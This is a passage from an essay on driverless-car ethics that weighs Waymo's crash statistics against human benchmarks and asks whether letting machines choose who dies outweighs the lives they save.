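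The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, and in some circumstances their senior managers can be guilty too. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Separate inspectors will investigate crashes to reduce future risks, not to establish blame. This should encourage engineers to speak openly, though it may frustrate a family that wants someone to blame.

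### A reason to forbid a safer car?

Suppose that even under the best possible law, no one would be to blame for some deaths. In an invented example, human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and someone is to blame for 70 of those deaths. Driverless cars would kill 60 people a year, and someone would be to blame for 10 of those deaths. The number of deaths with no one to blame would rise from 30 to 50, but 40 fewer people would die each year.

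Forbidding the cars for this reason would mean accepting 40 extra deaths so that more deaths could be blamed on someone. That would be hard to justify to the people of the city beforehand. The cars would lower each person's risk of being killed, provided they didn't shift danger onto a particular group, and most people would surely prefer that to a better chance of their family seeing someone punished if they were killed.

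Sparrow might reply that we owe the people killed more than a reduction in deaths. He thinks that in war we owe an enemy someone who can answer for the decision to kill him. But a driverless car isn't built to kill, and a city can show respect for a dead pedestrian by requiring careful design, an honest explanation and compensation for her family. If a company refused to provide these, that would be a good reason to take its cars off the road, as California did with Cruise.

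A gap in responsibility could also lead to more deaths if companies that escaped blame became careless. That danger is a stronger argument against weak liability rules than against the cars, because lawmakers can make a company pay for deaths even when nobody there did anything wrong.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome these gaps. People often face choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss, and having to answer for them is a heavy burden. Handing such a choice to a machine could relieve them of it. The argument has some appeal for a driver who would otherwise have to live with having hit one person to avoid another. It is less appealing when applied to a company, which could use it to avoid explaining a rule its own engineers wrote.

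The responsibility gap is therefore at most a reason against driverless cars that other reasons could outweigh, and it gives little support to the absolute principle. If someone could fairly answer for each killing, Sparrow's objection would disappear but Asaro's would remain, because a company can accept responsibility afterwards without any human having decided whether the person should die.

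## Do driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers?

In the invented city above, driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers. On real streets, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers. They probably kill fewer too, but the evidence for that is much weaker, because human drivers would be in only about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered.

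### Injuries per mile

The most thorough peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat, up to January 2025. Per mile, the cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments than human drivers on similar roads in the same places. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers.

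Waymo conducted the study and supplied the mileage data. The crash data come from reports that every operator of driverless cars must send to NHTSA.

Waymo announced newer figures on 24 September 2026. Its *Safety Impact* web page, which includes downloadable data, covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. It counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

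| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row depends on very few crashes. Judging by the percentages, Waymo's cars had three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance has a large effect on such a small count, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The real number could also be higher than three, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get one in time.

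Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding motorways. American drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for this. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense districts.

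Both adjustments are reasonable, but both can make Waymo look better. Without the first, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The second is harder to check by hand, so it helps that another team did not use it.

### The insurers' study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which The Drive describes as a nonprofit backed by the insurance industry. The study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. It also isn't wholly separate from Waymo, because it uses Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

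The team's main problem was that companies have to report very minor contacts, while human drivers often don't report a scratched bumper. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They removed incidents that were not crashes on public roads with the software driving, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of these, even counting the doubtful cases.

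Waymo's cars, driving with no human at the wheel, were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (confidence interval 68% to 89%).

The two studies found roughly the same reduction in injuries but used very different human benchmarks. The next table compares Waymo's latest injury rates with both benchmarks.

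| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Humans, Waymo's benchmark | Humans, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes would account for nearly all of the difference between the benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as IIHS's. Much of the rest of that gap probably exists because IIHS's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo's cars do much of their driving in the dense centre.

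Comparing Waymo's cars with the IIHS human rates is unfair to Waymo, because Waymo's count includes even alleged minor injuries, while the IIHS rates include only crashes that police recorded. Even so, Waymo's rate is lower in all four cities, by 47% to 63%. The claim that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes therefore doesn't depend on Waymo's choice of benchmark, though the claim of 90% fewer in San Francisco does.

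Waymo's lower injury rate may be partly due to empty cars rather than better driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside who could be injured. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries. This is a good reply, because empty cars can't explain a drop in crashes violent enough to set off airbags.

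The evidence about cyclists is less settled. Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts. Teoh and colleagues found three cyclist crashes of any severity that someone might have reported to the police, a slightly higher rate per mile than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anything from about 60% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's much larger count is better evidence, but nobody outside the company has yet confirmed it with a comparable number of crashes.

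### Why deaths take longer to compare

In the places and years that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about one fatal crash over 50 million miles. Waymo's cars were in none over that distance, but human drivers would also have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Injury crashes are more than 60 times as common as fatal ones even in the IIHS figures, so a difference in injury crashes can be detected over far fewer miles.

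Statisticians have a shortcut for judging a record with no deaths, called the rule of three. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without a death is about e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So after *N* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that

death rate < 3 ÷ N

The usual example uses an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is lower, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. If one person dies, the distance rises to about 435 million miles, and if two die, to nearly 580 million.

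Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and drives millions more each week, so it has now passed 275 million. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. Companies reported no deaths to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. At least three people have died since then:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding driver ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo car. A man in another car died.
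- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car. Another driver then hit him and left the scene.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A driver hit a man, who then struck a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The list leaves out Elaine Herzberg because the Uber car that killed her had a human operator. From what is known, a human driver or rider started each of the three crashes on the list.

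The 271.3 million miles include the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe but not the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city that Waymo's totals don't cover. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo's cars were in at least two and, judging by its count of serious crashes, probably no more than three. If they were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, and of three or fewer about 15%. This suggests that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, but researchers usually require a chance below 5%. The calculation is also rough, because the human figures stop at 2024 and come from a different mix of cities.

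If we count only deaths that a driverless car caused, there seem to be none, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. But we would then have to lower the human rate too, because human drivers don't cause every fatal crash they are in. If they cause half, their rate is also about 1.1, and the comparison is still undecided.

Waymo agrees that its cars haven't driven enough miles to assess deaths separately. It points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the test itself and used only crashes that human drivers had got into, so the test couldn't reveal fatal crashes that the software would cause and a human would have avoided.

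### School buses and the child in Santa Monica

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In October 2025, NHTSA began an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving round a school bus that had stopped to let children off, as Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses in Austin. The company said it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November, and it filed a recall in December.

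The correction may not have worked. NHTSA has opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed the new software. At least one of these, in Austin in January 2026, was partly caused by the human remote agent's wrong answer.

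Waymo reported in its recall filing that it had no collisions with anyone in these incidents, so they don't raise its injury rate. A fleet could pass many buses before it hit a child, so a low crash rate can't settle whether the cars handle school buses safely.

Waymo lists seven injury crashes with pedestrians up to June 2026, against 93 predicted for human drivers. The collision with a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica is presumably one of the seven, but it is still worth investigating separately. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that a crossing guard was on duty and that several vehicles were double-parked along the street. NHTSA's investigation also covers how the software is meant to respond to such signs that children are near, and how Waymo responded afterwards.

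Waymo's statistics could be right even if investigators conclude that a careful driver would have slowed down before the girl appeared. Human drivers may hit children more often overall and still drive more cautiously than Waymo's cars outside a particular school. A fleet average can't show whether the software has this kind of weakness.

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an earlier investigation into 17 crashes and five possible traffic violations by Waymo cars. It closed the case in July 2025, after Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because their software could make them drive into gates and chains.

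### The critics and the limits of the data

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, concluded from earlier data that Waymo's and Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. Results like hers depend heavily on which crashes are counted. IIHS judged that 78% of the crashes it examined were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Counting all of them for driverless cars, but only crashes in police records for human drivers, would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

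Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make an average fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as human drivers.

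Philip Koopman's objections are harder to answer with better statistics. He has long warned against claiming that driverless cars save lives before they have driven far enough to show it. He also argues that a good average doesn't excuse careless driving in a particular case, or shifting risk onto people such as pedestrians. Waymo's data don't refute the first two objections, but they partly answer the one about shifting risk, because its injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are each more than 80% below its benchmark. Waymo has no similar figures for smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or children near schools.

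Others think that the average human driver is too easy to beat. Streetsblog (2026) wrote in its headline about the IIHS study that Waymo had passed a "way too low" bar. The human rate includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at their phones, and the IIHS team say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". The human average is still the right comparison for asking what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic. We can't tell from the data how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

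Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, while many human drivers have old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that tested this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

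The choice of roads matters more. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The comparisons exclude motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. That could mean Waymo drives more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder, but there are no mileage figures by speed limit to check this. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, so its cars may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher.

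None of this evidence applies to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage, and that IIHS could do so only for Waymo. Early data suggest that crash rates can differ a lot between companies. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars had more crashes per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. Cruise had reported less than a million driverless miles by then, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to use Waymo's record as evidence that the cars of a company that doesn't publish its mileage are safe.

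A lower rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total. Robotaxis drive extra miles between passengers. If a robotaxi drives 1.5 miles for every mile that someone would otherwise have driven, an 82% lower injury rate still means 73% fewer injury crashes. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken a train, every crash the robotaxi has is an additional one. The result depends on which journeys the service replaces, so Waymo can't be right in general when it argues that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80% before it caused a net increase in crashes.

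### Does human error cause 90% of crashes?

Investigators in a NHTSA survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007 assigned the "critical reason" to a driver in 94% of cases. The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events leading to a crash, and NHTSA warned against reading it as the cause. Supporters of driverless cars often say, usually on the basis of this survey, that human error causes more than 90% of crashes, and infer that software could prevent nearly all of them.

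For example, if a driver fails to notice a child stepping out from behind a parked van, the survey would probably assign the critical reason to the driver, but a lower speed limit or a ban on parking near the crossing might have prevented the crash just as well. Many crashes need several things to go wrong, and the survey attributes the last of them to the driver. Since humans drove practically all the cars, nearly every driving mistake was bound to be human.

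The inference also assumes that a machine would avoid the mistake. Software doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, and it can watch in every direction at once. But many drivers crash because they choose to go too fast or leave too little room, and a driverless car will make the same mistake if its planner allows the same speeds and gaps. In 2020, IIHS researchers estimated that driverless cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they only perceived the road better than people and never became incapacitated. To prevent most of the rest, they would also have to drive more cautiously than people.

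Machines also make mistakes that humans rarely make. Suppose software prevents 80 of every 100 crashes that human drivers would have had, but causes 30 that they would have avoided. Crashes would fall from 100 to 50, which is a large improvement but far smaller than one would expect from the 94% figure. If the software caused 80 new crashes, there would be no improvement. Crash rates are better evidence because they include both the crashes that software prevents and the ones it causes.

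Some of the added crashes may come in clusters, because every car in a fleet can run the same software. In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, after both had misjudged which way it would move. A company can correct such a mistake in every car at once, while human drivers learn very little from each other's mistakes. But a correction can fail, and NHTSA's query about school buses is meant to find out whether one worked.

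## If the machine is safer, does that defeat the principle?

Waymo's record suggests, without yet proving, that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Many people would think this settles the matter. In steps, their argument is:

1. Driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers making the same journeys.
2. If one way of making those journeys kills fewer people than another, we should allow it unless something about it is bad enough to outweigh the lives saved.
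3. Letting a machine choose who dies is not bad enough to outweigh them.
4. So we should allow driverless cars, even if they sometimes choose who dies.

The first premise depends on crash data. The second compares only two ways of travelling and ignores who dies. Someone who holds the absolute principle rejects the third, so more evidence of lives saved won't persuade them. They would need a reason that doesn't rest only on the number of deaths.

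### Drunk robots

Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, and Mark Howard argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. But they also argue that it should be illegal for humans to drive once the cars pose less risk to other people than human drivers do.

The argument starts from rights. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. Every driver puts others at risk, and the public accepts this as long as it seems necessary for getting about. Laws against drink-driving show that people resent any risk beyond that. If a machine could make the same journey with less danger to others, the extra risk from a human driver would no longer be necessary. Nobody would let a company sell a robot that drove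 like a drunk when better robots were available, and by then a sober human would be no better than that robot.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law in this direction. A person injured in a crash might sue a driver for taking the wheel of a car that could have driven itself more safely, or sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. People keep their cars for about ten years, so they think governments would probably begin by banning manual driving in new cars.

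Defenders of the absolute principle will find this argument harder to dismiss, because it appeals to each pedestrian's claim not to be put in needless danger. But that claim also counts against many things we already allow. Devices that stop cars from speeding would also save many lives, and few people want governments to require them. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a speed limiter as a restriction and self-driving as an improvement. That may explain why the public would treat the two differently, but it doesn't justify doing so. If it is wrong to put others at needless risk, driving without a limiter is probably wrong already.

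The argument also depends on which human drivers the machine is safer than. Sparrow and Howard note that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose the most reckless tenth of drivers cause 55 of every 100 deaths, the rest cause 45, and everyone drives equally far. A machine 20% safer than the average driver would cause 80 deaths if it replaced everybody. If it replaced only the reckless tenth, there would be 53 deaths, 8 caused by machines and 45 by the remaining drivers.

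Sparrow and Howard think that people who judge policies by their overall results should introduce the machines as soon as they are safer than the average driver. Someone influenced by Kant might wait until they are safer than most drivers, or even the best, because careful drivers who switched earlier would face more danger for the benefit of others. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to make this improvement quickly, and think governments should lean towards saving the most lives in the meantime. But in the example, a ban on human driving would cause 27 more deaths than taking only the reckless drivers off the road. A human driver is like a drunk robot only if the machine is safer than that driver.

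### The case for not waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect cars would cost lives. They used a model to compare 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
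| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures, and in most of them over the short term too.

These results come from a model, not from observations of real cars. The user enters assumptions about how quickly the cars will spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model does not predict either rate.

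Driverless cars that are 10% safer and drive 20% of all miles would prevent roughly 2 of every 100 deaths, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles would prevent roughly 72. Most of the benefit therefore comes later, when the cars are common and much safer. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve by driving on public roads, so in the early scenario they become about 90% safer by 2035, five years before any go on sale in the late scenario. If companies could improve them as fast through simulation and small trials, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths.

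Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, when RAND published the report. RAND states that neither he nor the company influenced it.

Neither scenario has come true. Waymo runs a limited taxi service instead of selling cars, and its injury rate is already far more than 10% below the human rate. The question of whether driverless cars are being deployed too early now arises mainly for companies that haven't published enough data for anyone to judge.

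### A hundred deaths or forty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region and driverless cars would kill 40. Of those 40, 30 would also have died with human drivers and 10 would have lived. Switching to driverless cars would therefore save 70 people and kill 10 others, a net gain of 60 lives a year.

Each of the ten could truthfully have complained that they would have lived if the region had kept its human drivers. But if it had, each of the 70 could have made the same complaint about that decision. Both complaints are about the loss of a life, and seven times as many people could make the second. The ten would have a stronger complaint if their deaths were due to more than bad luck, for example if the company knew about a fault and didn't correct it.

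The figure of ten is also uncertain. If every car in the region drove differently, people would meet different cars at different moments. A woman whom a human driver would have hit at 8:15 crosses safely, while a man who would have been safe in the old traffic steps out in front of a driverless car. Possibly none of the 40 would have died under human driving. There would then be 100 people saved and 40 new victims, still a net gain of 60. A new roundabout also changes who dies, so if new victims were enough to rule out a change, they would rule out most road improvements.

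Contractualist philosophers, who hold roughly that a rule is acceptable only if it can be justified to each person it affects, disagree about whether it matters that nobody could name the ten beforehand. On the *ex ante* version, we consider people's prospects before anyone knows who will die. If everyone in the region is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk of death falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000, and each is seven times as likely to be saved as to be a new victim, so nobody has reason to object. The German commission defended its rule on reducing injuries in much the same way. On the *ex post* version, we must also justify the rule to the people who actually die.

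The *ex ante* version gives an odd result if someone finds a list of the ten names the day before the cars arrive and warning those people wouldn't help. The ten now have every reason to object, so the *ex ante* version seems to forbid the cars, even though the same number of people would die as before. Rüger finds this priority for identified people troubling, rejects an argument for it by the philosopher Johann Frick, and recommends an amended *ex post* approach instead.

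Rüger seems right to be troubled, because a death is no less bad when nobody foresaw it. The best answer to the ten is that 70 other people would have had the same complaint, whether or not there is a list.

### Three replies from a defender of the principle

Under the absolute principle, how the victims die matters more than how many die. Suppose that 39 of the 40 die because a car failed to detect them or couldn't stop in time. The other dies because a car swerved into her on the pavement to avoid killing three people in the road.

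| Reply | What the region does | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the cost | Keeps human drivers | 100 |
| Narrow the principle to chosen killings | Allows driverless cars that never swerve into a bystander | 42 |
| Allow a threshold | Allows the swerve if enough lives depend on it | 40 or 42 |

A defender can accept the extra deaths and say that no machine may choose to kill, so the region must do without driverless cars. This position is consistent. Many people think that torture is always wrong, even when it would save lives, and don't change their minds when someone invents a case with more lives at stake. But here the region would give up 60 lives a year to prevent one killing that a machine chose. It could prevent that killing with far less loss of life by changing the software.

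The second reply **narrows the principle** so that it forbids only a car choosing to kill someone. If the cars always brake in their lane, the woman on the pavement lives and the three people in the road die, so the total rises from 40 to 42. The region still saves 58 lives, and no car chooses to kill anyone. The safety argument barely conflicts with this version, since nearly all of the benefit comes from ordinary driving. A defender still has to justify the two extra deaths and explain why steering into someone is worse than failing to stop, but that is much easier than defending a version that leads to 60 more deaths. If the principle covers only machines built to kill, it doesn't forbid the swerve either.

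A defender of the principle could allow a threshold, forbidding driverless cars to choose victims unless enough lives depended on it. Some philosophers think that certain acts are wrong even when they would save more lives, but that preventing a large enough disaster can justify them. For example, someone might refuse to kill one innocent person to save five but agree to do it to save a million.

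The difficulty is deciding whether to count the lives saved by one swerve or by many. One swerve saves two lives on balance, which is surely below any threshold worth having. But a fleet that swerves once a year saves 20 lives in ten years, and fleets across a continent might save thousands. If the threshold were 1,000 lives, software forbidden in one region would become permissible once enough other regions had installed it, though nothing about any single swerve had changed. It seems better to apply the threshold to each swerve, but then a swerve would hardly ever reach it.

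With any threshold, the principle is also no longer absolute. It still differs from an ordinary pro tanto reason, because below the threshold the number of lives saved doesn't count at all. This makes the change at the threshold abrupt. If the threshold is 50, saving 49 people can't justify the act but saving 50 can.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

Someone can reject all three replies and still doubt the safety argument, because some people may be in more danger even if total deaths fall. Suppose 70 of the 100 people whom human drivers kill are in cars and 30 are on foot, while 5 of the 40 whom driverless cars kill are in cars and 35 are on foot. Total deaths fall by 60, but five more pedestrians die. People who can't afford a car would then face more danger so that people in cars could be safer.

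Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that its cars have not had this effect, but another company's cars might. Sparrow and Howard's argument partly guards against this, because it is based on risk to other people and leaves out benefits to passengers.

Pedestrians' lack of consent is a weaker objection than it first seems. Passengers agree to the risk by getting into the car, while pedestrians don't, but pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. If the region must impose one of the two risks on them without their agreement, the smaller one is easier to justify. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* deals with the conditions under which people could justify this kind of routine, socially useful but risky activity to one another.

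Drivers impose similar risks on each other, and all of them get something in return. A robotaxi company collects the fares, while a pedestrian who never rides in its cars may gain nothing except whatever safety they bring. So it matters a good deal to him that the cars are safer, and he can reasonably want an independent check and some say in whether they come to his street. Keeping human drivers would not give him that say, but a public vote could.

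*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites 2018 research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. This makes it harder for drivers to object on pedestrians' behalf, though a favourable view isn't consent.

### Safer than what?

The first premise compares driverless cars with human driving as it is now. The region could also fit cars with better emergency braking and speed limiters, lower its speed limits and run more buses. If these measures cut the deaths that human drivers cause from 100 to 60, driverless cars would save 20 lives a year instead of 60. A defender of the principle who chose to keep human drivers despite the extra deaths would then be giving up a third as many lives.

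Sparrow and Howard themselves point out that the law tolerates far more risk than it would under a lower speed limit. They think cities might benefit most from driverless minibuses to and from railway stations, not from private cars. More car travel would reduce the gain. They cite an estimate that older people, disabled people and people without a licence might increase total driving by up to 14% if cars drove themselves. At the same death rate per mile, a 14% increase would raise the 40 deaths to about 46, though those people could also travel more freely.

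The right comparison depends on who is deciding. An official who can only grant or refuse a company's permit this year should compare the cars with existing traffic. A parliament has less excuse for using only that comparison, because it also sets speed limits and pays for buses, and so can make existing traffic safer. RAND's model partly allows for such changes, since users can enter how much safer ordinary cars will become.

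The measures can also be combined. A slower driverless car can stop in a shorter distance, so it will less often have to choose between hitting one person and another. Anyone who objects to machines making that choice has an extra reason to want lower speeds.

### How safe people say the cars must be

In surveys, most people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans to imagine a ride-sharing service. Half chose the lowest level of safety they would accept from a self-driving car, and the other half chose the lowest they would accept from a human driver whose safety record they knew. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level in RAND's early scenario.

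People who thought they drove very safely demanded a safer machine. The typical participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey, of 896 people, the typical participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

A third study, with 1,925 participants, tested whether correcting this overconfidence would make people demand less safety. Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. These participants then lowered their rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less safety from a human driver, but not significantly less from a self-driving car. On average across the study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

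Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, then. Some of these people may also be right about themselves, since a careful driver could be worse off in a car that is only safer than the average driver. But their own driving is irrelevant to the pedestrians around them, who need to know whether the machine is safer than the person it replaces.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, measured the demand for safety differently. They showed 549 people in South Korea a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked how acceptable each was. Some participants judged the risks of human-driven cars and others those of self-driving ones. For each group, the team worked out what level of risk a given share of people would accept. They then compared the results with those from 499 people in China, where Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) had introduced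 the method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* For deaths, people wanted self-driving cars to be about 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China.

In a further experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined riding in either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi, each as safe as the average human driver. They were less willing to accept the risk in the self-driving taxi. Lower trust, rather than fear of the car, accounted for the difference.

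The cars in the invented region are only 2.5 times as safe as human drivers, so they would fail the Korean and Chinese standards. An extra 60 people would die each year that the region waited for cars that would kill about 20 people a year instead of 40. Waymo's reported injury rate is between a sixth and a fifth of its human benchmark. If the same were true of deaths, its cars would meet the standards.

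But people don't hold ordinary traffic to the standards they give in surveys. Half of the Koreans would accept human-driven cars only if they killed no more than about 1 person in 100,000 a year, but the actual rate was 8.5. Liu and colleagues observe that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of driving. The same could happen with driverless cars once people are used to them. Shariff and colleagues also warn that their participants were asked about a future they hadn't experienced.

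Even a mistaken demand can lead to deaths if regulators ignore it. Kalra feared that one crash by a fairly safe car might cause a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The risk of a backlash is a reason for caution about public opinion, but it isn't evidence that the cars wrong anybody.

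The surveys provide some evidence about whether people treat the principle as absolute. More participants accepted self-driving cars as the risk fell, which looks more like many of them weighing a strong reason against others than refusing absolutely. But the questions were about riding in the cars and the overall risk of a crash, so someone could accept a very safe car and still refuse to let it choose a victim.
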